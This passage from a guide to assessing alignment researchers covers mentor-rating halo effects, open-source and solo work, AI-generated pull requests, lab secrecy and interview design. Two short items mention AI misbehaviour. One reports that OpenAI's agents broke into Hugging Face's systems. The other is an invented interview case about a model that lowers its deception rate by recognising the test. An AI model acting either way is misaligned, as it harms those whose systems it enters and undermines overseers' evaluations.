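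The analysis attributes this to the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of someone affects every rating they get. For instance, a mentor who is delighted with a fellow's experiments may also rate their knowledge of AI safety highly without having seen much of it. The correlations don't prove this, because good researchers may really know more about the field. But the four ratings contribute almost equally to the common factor, and it's hard to see why commitment to the mission should be so closely tied to technical skill, so halo is probably part of the explanation. Mentors do seem to make some distinctions, since a second pattern accounts for 21 to 23% of the variation (the commentary says 10 to 15%).

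The halo effect makes it harder to judge any selection test. A coding test could predict how fast someone writes reliable software, but its accuracy would hardly show in a rating that mostly reflects whether the mentor was pleased overall.

Separate grades for the fellows' research plans agree only weakly with the mentors' ratings. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. Perhaps a research plan and three months of work demand different skills, or perhaps one or both sets of scores are mostly noise. If only half of the variation in mentors' ratings reflected real performance, a test whose true correlation with performance was 0.3 would show a correlation of about 0.2. Studying only admitted fellows could lower it further.

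A programme could reduce these problems by asking a second person who doesn't know the application scores to grade each fellow's final write-up. It could also ask mentors about events instead of qualities, such as whether the fellow found a serious error in their own results or dropped an experiment that wasn't working.

The ratings are still useful to an employer considering a former fellow. In each cohort, mentors gave 25% to 35% of fellows an average rating of at least 8 out of 10. An employer who knows only that someone got into MATS can't tell whether they were in that group, but the mentor can.

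### The trainees who failed the central screen

Neel Nanda chooses his fellows separately, using a long research task and then several weeks of training. Twenty-three of his trainees also went through the ordinary MATS process for the tenth cohort, and the central review rejected 14 of them. Eight of those 14 (57%) still got ranked, as did five of the nine who passed (56%). None of the 892 other empirical applicants whom the central review rejected got ranked.

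The central review may have missed eight good researchers whom a better test found, but the figures don't establish this. Nanda may have ranked the eight himself, in which case the figures show only that he and the central review disagreed. MATS had announced about eight places in his stream, and 13 of the 23 trainees got ranked, so he may have ranked more people than he could take, or other streams may have wanted some of them. The analysis doesn't show which happened. If other mentors chose the eight, they may have been responding to the training itself, which ran from 2 February to 6 March 2026 and gave the trainees new work to show.

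The commentary also claims that the composite correctly identified these 14 people as below the bar. But it gives the cut-off as 0.00 and their average composite as 2.12, and those figures can't both be right if all 14 were below the cut-off. Comparing mentors' ratings of the eight with their ratings of fellows who came through the central review would give the first real evidence about who was mistaken, though with only eight people it would still be weak.

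### Other programmes that checked

*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes how a student group checked its own selection process. The group promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and runs an introductory fellowship. Its organisers scored applicants after interviews, admitted about 15 each time, and later ranked the fellows by how involved they had become with the group. In four cohorts, the correlations between interview score and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

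There were so few fellows that these results rule out very little. The 95% interval for spring 2020, for example, ran from −0.67 to 0.66. One reader pointed out that height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players, even though teams are right to choose tall ones. The organisers replied that in some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so the fellows covered most of the range of interviewees. That is a fair answer for those terms, but the samples are still small. The outcome measured was also involvement in a student group, which is very different from research skill.

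Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues had far more data. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, they studied 4,659 alumni of American programmes that train doctors to do research, and looked more closely at 593 graduates of two of them. None of the measures they examined, including grades and admission test scores, predicted performance in the programme, later research effort or type of workplace. This held even when they combined the measures or compared the top and bottom fifths.

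Small samples can't explain that result, but selection might, because everyone in the data had got into a demanding programme and those with weak grades presumably had something else in their favour. The result gives a committee choosing between two strong candidates a good reason to ignore a small difference in test scores, but it doesn't show what would happen if the committee admitted people with poor scores. The referees' ratings did predict publications in Hall and colleagues' study, and those ratings, like the MATS reviewers' scores, were judgements of actual research.

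A programme can only find out how well its tests work by learning what happens to people with low scores. It could follow rejected applicants, but the fellowship itself may improve or discourage those it admits, which would skew a comparison between the two groups. The Yale organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The following autumn, the organisers used a better method and admitted everyone they interviewed, which would let them compare people across the full range of scores.

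MATS could give ten of its 120 places by lottery to applicants just below the admission cutoff. After three cohorts it would have 30 such fellows, enough to detect a gap of about half a standard deviation between them and the other fellows. If there were no gap, MATS could shorten its application. It would give up little by trying this, since the ten people displaced would be those who had barely made the cutoff.

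## Solo writing, open-source tools and independent projects

MATS reviewers' scores for past work combined applicants' solo work with work by large teams. An assessor can separate the two by looking for public work with few authors. In the signal model, a solo project reveals far more about its author than a paper with 25 equal authors does about any one of them. Which ability a solo project reveals depends on the kind of work.

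A solo post on a research forum shows which question someone thought worth asking and how they reason. A reader can check whether the author took the best rival explanation seriously, and the comments may show how the author reacted when somebody found a mistake. The post and comments don't show whether the author can write reliable software.

A tool that other researchers use shows engineering skill and a willingness to be useful. Its maintainer has probably answered strangers' bug reports, written instructions and kept the code working after the interesting work was done. But users tell a maintainer what they need, so a good tool is weaker evidence of skill at choosing problems.

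A replication by a small team mainly shows how well the team can execute, because the problem and the method come from someone else's paper. Outside replicators have to make the method work without the original lab's computing resources or staff. A good replication also reports what didn't help. In their joint write-up on circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried two plausible changes to the method on GPT-2, a small public model, and neither clearly improved their main measure.

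### Five authors and one graphics processor

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) outside the frontier labs. They trained sparse autoencoders on two small public models and used language models to test how well a short description of each feature predicted when it was active. Their features scored better than directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage was minimal in the last layer. Cunningham was later listed eleventh of 26 authors on Anthropic's 2024 paper.

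Anthropic's team published *Towards Monosemanticity*, its paper on finding features this way, about a month later. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists more than 20 authors for that paper in its references. Each of the smaller team's training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, and the team's code is public. An assessor could repeat a run in an afternoon, which is impossible with most lab papers.

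The paper has other signs of careful work. One table shows the first five features in the team's arbitrary numbering instead of the five best, including one with a negative score. Cunningham and colleagues report that replacing one layer's activity with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Research taste includes this kind of scepticism about one's own results, and in a team of five it's fairly easy to find out who insisted on it.

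It is harder to tell who chose the problem. The paper builds on an earlier report whose first author is this paper's last author, so that person may deserve most of the credit for the direction, and the others for making it work and testing it.

Even with a team of five, it is hard to tell who did what. Three of the authors have an asterisk for equal contribution. If each had a weight of 0.3 and the other two had 0.05 each, the paper would remove about 7% of the uncertainty about each of the three, slightly less than the 8% for a clear leader among 25 authors. With five equal authors, the figure would be about 3%, still more than 20 times as high as for one of 25 equal authors. The order of names doesn't show who contributed most, because the preprint's fourth author is listed first in the conference version that *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* cites.

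The team also received donated computing from a cloud company, through the research group EleutherAI, and credits from OpenAI for the automated scoring. Two authors had grants, a third had support from MATS, and several OpenAI researchers discussed the experiments with the team. This is much less help than a lab provides, but an equally able person without those contacts might not have produced the paper.

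### How to read a repository

TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models, and SAELens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, are two of the open-source tools that alignment researchers use. Each has a public repository, which stores the code along with a history of who changed what. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. An assessor with an hour to spend on a contributor to such a tool could look in these places:

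| Part of the record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The first weeks of the code | Which design the author chose and what they left out |
| Their comments on other people's pull requests | Whether they find real faults and can explain them |
| Their answers to bug reports | Whether they can trace a cause from a stranger's vague description |
| Reviewers' comments on their own changes | How much correction they needed, and whether they needed the same correction twice |
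| The year after the first release | Whether they kept the tool working when its users' needs changed |

The first row matters most when assessing someone who will start new projects. For example, a library's early authors have to decide whether to support many models roughly or a few models exactly, and later contributors have to work within that decision. The assessor can read an author's reasons in the public discussion of that choice, if there is one, or ask about them in an interview.

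Circuit Tracer, which draws circuit-tracing graphs, is an example of a tool maintained after its release. According to Lindsey and colleagues, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released it with support for two small models and one of the two main types of substitute network. Later versions added a third model and the other type, which Anthropic's original papers had used. By the time of the write-up, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. This suggests demand, but one enthusiast can make hundreds of graphs, and the website's builders deserve some of the credit.

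Counting commits (saved changes) is a poor substitute for reading them. One programmer may commit every few minutes and another once a day, and a maintainer who spends a week reviewing other people's code may add none. Results can also depend heavily on how credit is divided. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, lasting differences between people typically explained about 24% of the variation in impact when the researchers divided credit for a project in proportion to commits, but about 12% when they divided it equally among the main committers.

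### Whether open-source work helps people get hired

Employers say they value this kind of evidence. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) describes an interview study by Marlow and Dabbish in which people involved in hiring found GitHub activity more reliable than a list of skills. The most convincing signs were years of commitment to one project and contributions to well-regarded ones. But employers looked only at what they could verify quickly, so they may rarely read the review comments. *The Open Source Resume* (2025), based on interviews with US hiring managers about entry-level jobs, concludes that open-source work may help students get hired, but only with sustained involvement in several areas.

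Many developers think open-source work helped them get hired. In the *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), about 2,000 people rated how important this work had been in getting their current job. About 30% called it very important and 22% somewhat important. Among those who had contributed before they were hired, the two groups together made up 60%. But people may overrate the importance of their own efforts, and the survey has no comparison group of similar developers without open-source work, so it can't show how many would have got the job anyway.

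None of this shows that the employers were right to be impressed. The study of package careers comes closer, because it tests whether the impact of some of a person's projects predicts the impact of the rest. It measured a project's impact by how many other software packages depended on it, then split each person's projects into two random halves. Among people with at least three projects, the correlation between the average impacts of the two halves was 0.29. Among those with at least ten, it was 0.53. The timing of a person's biggest success was close to random, so an assessor should care more about consistency across many projects than about one recent success.

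The correlation of 0.53 is between two measures of popularity, though it is high by the standards of selection measures. Someone with a large audience will find users for their next package more easily. The study also cites earlier research in which pull request acceptance varied with the contributor's apparent gender and country. Also, few alignment researchers have ten public tools.

### When good writing stopped predicting good work

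The best evidence on how language models affect written signals comes from a market for small coding jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used Freelancer.com records of about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the job, and used click records to estimate roughly how long each one took to write.

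| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a clearly better proposal (one standard deviation) | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each additional point, among those hired | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more relevant one and were also more likely to do the job well. Employers could see only the proposal, not the time spent on it. After the site introduced an AI writing tool, proposals written with it had an average score of 11.9, and those that took longer scored lower. Time still predicted good work about as well as before, but the text employers read no longer reflected the applicant's effort.

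Proposal scores were more spread out in 2024 than before, so employers could still tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but they could no longer learn anything about the worker from the difference. An assessor who finds one applicant's research post much clearer than another's could likewise be wrong to conclude that the first applicant is the better researcher.

Galdin and Silbert also used a model of the market to simulate what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the best fifth of workers 19% less often and the worst fifth 14% more often. These are estimates for an extreme case, and both the simulation and the real data concern proposals that mostly took under two minutes to write. A research post that took three weeks contains experiments and decisions as well as prose. Its fluency has probably lost most of its value as a signal, but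 the choice of question and the quality of the checks have lost less. The size of that difference depends on how much of the research a model can do, and that share has risen a great deal since 2024.

### Contributions that maintainers don't want

Code contributions have a similar problem. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects, and compared 2025 with a projection from earlier trends. People submitted more pull requests than projected, and maintainers merged a smaller share of them. For one-time contributors, the merge rate was 18% below the projection. This method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in 2025, but developers' accounts also suggest that AI contributed, and several described people using it to produce contributions for their CVs.

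Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as low-quality AI output. They found 1,786, with the monthly count rising from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Only 14% of the submitters disclosed using AI. Hugging Face's Transformers, a machine-learning library that an applicant for alignment work might well contribute to, had 454, the most of any project.

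Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any pull requests that maintainers had labelled with words such as "slop", and two repositories accounted for 42% of the total. The search must have missed many similar pull requests that maintainers closed without comment. The labels can also be wrong, since some maintainers gave a concrete reason, such as code that failed to build, but others just thought the work looked AI-generated. An assessor shouldn't hold one such label against a candidate without reading the code.

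These pull requests also show why the amount of code means little. They added an average of 1,414 lines, but the median was 33, because a few were enormous. An assessor who ranked contributors by lines added would put the people who wrote those few at the top.

The most important loss for assessors may be in code review. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who wrote on a mailing list that contributors' patches used to reveal what confused them and which design decisions they struggled with, but "Now these gaps are smeared by LLM". A reviewer's comments are still informative if the contributor has to defend a decision over several exchanges, though a model can draft the contributor's replies too.

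A merged contribution to a project with strict reviewers may now be slightly better evidence, because more people are failing to get one. But some projects have responded to the increase in submissions by accepting work only from people they invite, so a newcomer may have no merged contributions because they weren't invited.

*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* compared the same people before and after the arrival of ChatGPT and found no detectable change in how much of their success followed the person from project to project. But the data end in September 2025 and each project needed two years to attract users, so the later projects all began by September 2023. The main comparison also covers only 421 people, all with a record from before 2020, so it excludes newcomers who learned to program with AI agents.

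### Why good researchers may have no solo work

Many people at frontier labs have published nothing alone. Some need the company's permission even for a blog post, and others don't see the point of publishing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. It also lists three reasons researchers outside universities have given for avoiding academic venues: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy.

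Suppose 20% of strong lab researchers have a good solo project, compared with 5% of the others, and half of all candidates are strong. Finding such a project raises the chance that a candidate is strong from 50% to 80%. Finding none lowers it only to 46%. Having no project would count more against someone who has just had a year's grant to work independently. If 80% of strong grantees and 40% of the others finish something worth showing, a grantee with nothing to show has only a 25% chance of being strong.

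Forum readers reward fluent writing and familiar names. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of the discussion site LessWrong, a writer has to gain the trust of existing members. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough, according to the magazine Transformer. An independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team told Transformer that it's much easier to choose people he already knows. An assessor who counts upvotes may therefore be measuring how well known the writer is in one community.

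Forum readers can also mistake old ideas for new ones. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic work and rediscover existing methods. When a writer claims a technique is new, the assessor could ask a specialist outside the alignment community whether it is. A rediscovery still shows ability, but it suggests the writer doesn't know the literature.

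Even good independent work leaves some skills untested. Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in an hour, while Anthropic's largest one needed engineers to spread the training over many chips. The smaller project doesn't show whether its researchers could do that, or would work well with the people who can. Lindsey and colleagues say that the behaviours replicators have studied in small models are often less exciting than those in Anthropic's models, so an outsider's results may look modest for reasons unrelated to skill. A hiring manager filling a post in large-scale engineering should give independent research less weight than a funder choosing someone to work alone.

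### When applicants know what counts

Some people in the field want fellowships to rely less on coding tests and academic records and more on projects that applicants started on their own. The case for this is strong, because someone who noticed a neglected problem, built a way to measure it and published the result has shown some motivation and has already done, on a small scale, what a fellowship is meant to teach.

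The usual reply is that applicants will game any criterion they know about. Places at MATS are scarce, so applicants have strong reason to produce whatever its selectors reward. There is evidence that people respond to such incentives, since the study of package careers cites research showing that developers increase their visible activity as a job search approaches.

Suppose 10% of applicants to a fellowship are strong, and that half of the strong ones and 10% of the others have a self-started project. An applicant with a project then has a 36% chance of being strong. Once the fellowship announces that projects count, perhaps 80% of strong applicants and 50% of the others will have one, and that chance falls to 15%. Selecting on projects would still be better than choosing at random, but a fellowship that had tested the criterion on earlier cohorts would expect it to work much better than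 it does.

How far the figure falls depends on how much effort imitation takes. Proposals on Freelancer.com stopped being informative once a good one took a click instead of real effort. A weekend project that a model mostly wrote is now easy to imitate. A tool that strangers have used for a year is much harder to imitate, because the applicant has to solve real users' problems, and anyone who does that just for an application has still done something useful. *The Open Source Resume* made use of this by having hiring managers write down the traits they wanted and how students could demonstrate them through open-source work, and promise to interview some of the students who did. Seeing these agreements made students more motivated to contribute.

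Keeping the criteria secret would probably be worse, because only people with friends in the programme would find out what counts. A better defence is to announce that self-started work counts, without specifying what form it should take, and question applicants about it live. Assessors can also give extra weight to work someone did when they weren't looking for a job.

A preference for visible projects does harm even if nobody games it. One alignment researcher says he spent an early internship mostly sitting and thinking, and produced a few blog posts that would have impressed few selectors, but believes it helped him think more deeply afterwards. If every fellowship rewards finished public work, fewer people will risk spending three months that way.

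## Judging work that is unpublished or confidential

Some of the most useful alignment research at a frontier lab may never be published. A researcher might notice that an unreleased model behaves badly under certain conditions, work out why, help fix it, and write it up in a document only colleagues can read. A funder reading that researcher's CV a year later would see a job title and no papers.

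### Why labs keep safety work private

A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes a better product, so a lab may not want rivals to copy it. A detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Experiments that found nothing rarely seem worth writing up, and researchers in a hurry may move on to the next model without writing up even the ones that worked.

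Commercial secrecy has increased over several years. Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* that in 2023 Google began holding back AI papers until it had a chance to use the findings in its products. One reason was concern that its published research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Albergotti (2024) wrote in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

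In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules again. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, as relayed in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers completely, and quotes one scientist who called being unable to publish "a career killer". DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

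According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. People who evaluate models routinely produce both kinds of result. If the scientists were right, an evaluator at a lab that does this may have a shorter public record than an equally good colleague who studies the internals of a small public model. The size of this effect is hard to know, because seven people's accounts can't show how often labs withhold research and labs don't seem to publish figures on it.

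Embargoes cause a milder problem. If someone finishes a paper every six months and each one is held for six months before release, they will have two papers out and a third on the way when they leave after a year and a half.

### What each contract term restricts

People often use "NDA" for any agreement that limits what a lab's staff can do or say, but three common terms in these agreements affect an assessment in quite different ways.

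| Term | What it restricts | What an assessor may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sharing the company's non-public information, usually even after leaving | Neither the candidate nor a referee can describe unpublished results |
| Non-disparagement | Criticising the company, often even when the criticism is true | Neither of them can blame a failed project on bad management |
| Non-compete | Working for a rival for a set period | The candidate has a gap between jobs, but can speak as freely as before |

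California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no non-competes, while British courts may enforce reasonable ones. A gap on a CV is therefore more likely to be due to a non-compete if the person worked in London.

Non-disparagement agreements have caused the most controversy. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they might lose equity they had already earned if they didn't sign such an agreement. Willison (2024) quotes a journalist who had seen the agreement and described it as a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it.

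On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it hadn't cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that the release covered a majority of past employees, so some of them may still be unable to criticise the company.

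A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in October 2026, when a research engineer who had resigned in London said that her contract banned her from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive then told staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also changed new hires' contracts so that the ban ends when they leave, but it left existing contracts unchanged. British law voids such a clause where it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a danger to health and safety, but a job reference would rarely count as one.

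Even an unenforceable clause can make people cautious. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one DeepMind employee thought the clause, if unenforceable, was basically meant to intimidate people. A candidate whose manager cancelled a good project for a bad reason may therefore be vague about why it ended, and an interviewer could easily mistake this for evasion.

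Referees may also fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them say the company told them it was for how they had dealt with outside safety organisations, and the third says it was over access to an executive's email. All three dispute the company's explanation. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies firing them for raising safety concerns and declines to debate the details.

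Outsiders can't settle this dispute, even with coverage such as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, and neither side's account is evidence about anyone's research ability. But the three researchers warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which seems plausible whoever is right. A funder should therefore infer almost nothing from a current employee sending two stiff sentences about a colleague.

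### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why people should often take withheld information as bad news. If candidates' best results have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each candidate can prove their score without giving anything up, an assessor who sees no results will put everyone at 50. Anyone above 50 then gains by showing their result. Those still silent now average 25, so those above 25 show theirs too. This continues until only the people with the worst results stay silent, and the assessor is right to rate them poorly.

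The argument holds only if the assessor knows that every candidate has a result and is free to show it. In 1985, Ronald Dye studied what happens when the audience can't tell whether there was anything to disclose. Suppose half the candidates have nothing they can show, for reasons unrelated to their ability, and can't prove it. The process then stops at about 41. Candidates with better results show them, and the assessor rates everyone else at about 41, because the silent group includes plenty of good people. If only one candidate in five has something to show, the process stops at about 47, so silence lowers the assessor's estimate of a candidate by only three points.

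Frontier labs are much closer to Dye's case. To an outsider, a researcher with an excellent result and no permission to publish looks the same as one with no result. The researcher may not even be free to explain that a paper was blocked. OpenAI's old exit agreement was an extreme example of this kind of secrecy. It covered criticism, not research results, but people who signed it could not disclose that it existed.

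An assessor can estimate how much a missing paper should count. Suppose half of a lab's researchers are strong, and 30% of the strong ones and 20% of the others publish something while there. Of 200 researchers, 70 strong ones and 80 others will have no paper, so a researcher without one still has about a 47% chance of being strong, compared with 60% for a researcher with one. If the lab let people publish freely, and 90% of the strong researchers and 60% of the others did so, a researcher without a paper would have a 20% chance of being strong.

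These percentages are invented, and the true ones could support the opposite conclusion. If a lab blocks the papers that would help its rivals most, its best researchers may publish less than their colleagues. If 20% of the strong researchers and 30% of the others published, having no paper would raise the chance that someone is strong from 50% to 53%.

A long gap in publication isn't necessarily worse than a short one. If the 30% and 20% applied independently to each year, five years without a paper would lower the chance from 50% to 34%. But the years usually aren't independent. If someone spends all five on a project the lab has classed as secret, that project explains the whole gap, and the fifth year without a paper adds hardly any evidence to the first.

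### The mathematicians who couldn't publish

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics in the United States published the idea in 1976, and RSA, a practical system that became widely used, followed soon afterwards. In December 1997, the British intelligence agency GCHQ revealed that its staff had discovered it first. James Ellis, who died a few weeks before the announcement, had shown by 1970 that it was possible in principle. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just joined the agency, found a method essentially the same as RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found another method the following year.

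In 1985, an outsider comparing Cocks with the American inventors would have seen a nearly blank record for him and famous ones for them, though their achievements were much the same. An assessor who treats a missing paper as a missing result can therefore go badly wrong. We can't infer from this case how often that happens, since historians tell the story only because the secret work was brilliant, and GCHQ's files presumably also contain a lot of ordinary mathematics.

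Cocks knew number theory, so an unclassified problem in that field would probably have shown how good he was. The same problem might not have shown Ellis's ability, because he had the original idea but couldn't find the mathematics to make it work. An assessor who can't see a candidate's past work needs to test whether the candidate can propose good questions as well as answer them.

Organisations with a lot of secret work can let insiders judge it. At American nuclear-weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore, colleagues with security clearances can read a scientist's classified reports, and experts from one laboratory can review work done at the other. Universities have more difficulty, because tenure committees usually ask scholars elsewhere to judge a candidate's work, and most of those scholars have no clearance. An academic whose work is mainly classified probably needs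 some open work as well.

An AI lab can use the first method for its own promotions. But no clearance covers several competing AI companies, so a lab hiring from a rival is in a position more like the university's. It has to judge the candidate on evidence they are free to share.

### Using system cards and incident reports

When labs release a new model, they often publish a system card (sometimes called a model card) that describes how they tested the model and what risks they found. Even if the card doesn't show who ran which test, an assessor can use it to learn what kind of work the lab does and to prepare better questions. For instance, the interviewer could pick one published test and ask the candidate how a dangerous model might pass it. A system card from a lab where the candidate has never worked is a safer choice, because someone who helped run a test may know about flaws in it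 that the lab hasn't disclosed.

A missing system card shows nothing about the people who did the testing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the company said it had tested the model before release. OpenAI had published its system card for Deep Research weeks late.

Incident reports can contain more direct evidence of skill. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Noticing missing data is an important research skill, and an employer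 interviewing one of the investigators could ask how the team spotted the gaps.

Readers should be more careful about what such a report leaves out. OpenAI redacted non-public information from this one. METR and Redwood say they also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledge that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected some of their decisions about what to write. If the report leaves an obvious question unanswered, an assessor shouldn't assume the investigators failed to ask it.

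Future reports may have similar gaps. According to two people cited by Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were, as recently as 5 October 2026, seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and says evaluators it has already worked with control their own conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anyone judging an evaluator by a published report should look for that disclosure first.

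### Questions about judgement instead of results

Candidates can usually explain how they think without revealing what they found. The questions on the left below are about the candidate's judgement, while those on the right could lead the candidate to breach confidentiality.

| Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|
| How do you check whether a surprising result is real? | What surprising results did your team get? |
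| What kind of evidence makes you give up on an idea? | Which ideas has your lab given up on? |
| How would you test this public model for deception? | How will your lab test its next model for deception? |
| What would you need from us to do your best work? | How much computing did your last project use? |

"What failed?" is one of the best questions to ask about a published team paper, but candidates may not be able to answer it about confidential work. Knowing that an expensive approach doesn't work can save a rival months, so a lab's failures may be as confidential as its successes. Candidates can often talk freely about failures from a PhD or an open-source project instead.

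A well-prepared candidate can answer general questions with principles they have never followed. An interviewer can make this harder by describing an invented evaluation, say one in which a model's rate of deceptive answers falls from 12% to 3% after a change in training, and asking what the candidate would check before believing the result. A good answer might be whether the model has learned to recognise the test. The interviewer can then add that the rate is still 12% on questions written by a different team, and see whether the candidate changes their mind.

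Every candidate can discuss an invented case, whatever confidentiality agreements they have signed. A poor answer is therefore evidence about the candidate's ability, unlike a refusal to discuss a past project.

### Referees who are free to speak

A reference can be especially valuable when the work is confidential, because the referee may be one of the few people who have seen it. The assessor should ask the candidate to suggest someone who knows the work and has the employer's permission to discuss the candidate. Some companies let staff confirm only a job title and dates, which shouldn't count against the candidate. A colleague who has since left the company may be freer to talk, but will normally still have a duty of confidentiality.

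It helps to start the call by telling the referee that you don't want confidential information. Referees can answer many of the questions suggested earlier for a middle author's referee, such as how much supervision the candidate needed, without describing the project. They shouldn't have to say which agreements they have signed, because a few may not be free to.

Sometimes the assessor's organisation employs a former colleague of the candidate, who may know exactly which internal result the candidate was responsible for. The colleague can give an opinion of the candidate but still owes their old employer confidentiality, so the hiring committee shouldn't press them for the reasons behind that opinion.

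### A fresh task on public material

An assessor can also set a work sample that uses only public models, data and documents. For example, the assessor could give candidates a published incident report and a day to plan a follow-up investigation, or ask them to find a flaw in a published evaluation and demonstrate it with a small experiment. The task shouldn't be too close to the candidate's current project, or they may have to choose between giving a worse answer and using something they know only from work. Candidates who have used a lab's private tools for two years will also need time to learn the public ones.

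Even a fairly weak test can outweigh a missing paper. In the earlier example, the researcher without a paper had a 47% chance of being strong and the one with a paper had a 60% chance. Suppose both take a task that 60% of strong researchers and 20% of the others pass. If the researcher without a paper passes and the other fails, their chances of being strong become 72% and 43%. The person grading their answers should not know which of them has published.

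### The line an assessor must not cross

Assessors should not try to get a company's secrets from a candidate or referee. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy is an improper way to acquire a trade secret, and acquiring one that way can be unlawful even if the assessor never uses it. Making a job offer depend on seeing an internal document would be an obvious example. Asking for "just a rough number" or a story with the names removed isn't much safer, because a rough number may be all a rival needs.

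If a candidate starts to reveal something confidential, the interviewer should stop them, avoid writing it down and get legal advice. One slip by a nervous person means little, but someone who keeps offering an old employer's secrets will probably do the same with a new employer's, which is a good reason not to hire them for sensitive work. Interviewers should also agree beforehand not to lower anyone's score for declining to answer on grounds of confidentiality, since otherwise they will reward candidates who reveal too much.

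A candidate may instead want to reveal that a lab is hiding a serious danger. Whistleblowing laws treat this differently from passing on a training method, but the protection often depends on whom the person tells. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, protects people who report a suspected violation of the law by disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. It has no similar protection for people who tell a hiring manager. The interviewer should suggest that the candidate speak to a lawyer before saying more, and should leave the matter out of the assessment.

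## Combining the evidence for a hire, a grant or a fellowship

An assessor may have a byline, a lab's name, a letter, an interview score and a graded task, and must combine them into one decision. Each piece adds more if it is reliable and tends to be wrong in different cases from the others.

### Why a second signal may add almost nothing

Suppose one signal correlates with later performance at r₁, another at r₂, and the two signals correlate with each other at r₁₂. With the best possible weights, the pair correlates with performance at R, where

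R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

If two signals have validities of 0.33 and 0.30 and correlate at 0.2, their combined validity, R, is about 0.41. If they correlate at 0.7, R is about 0.34, only 0.01 higher than the first signal's validity.

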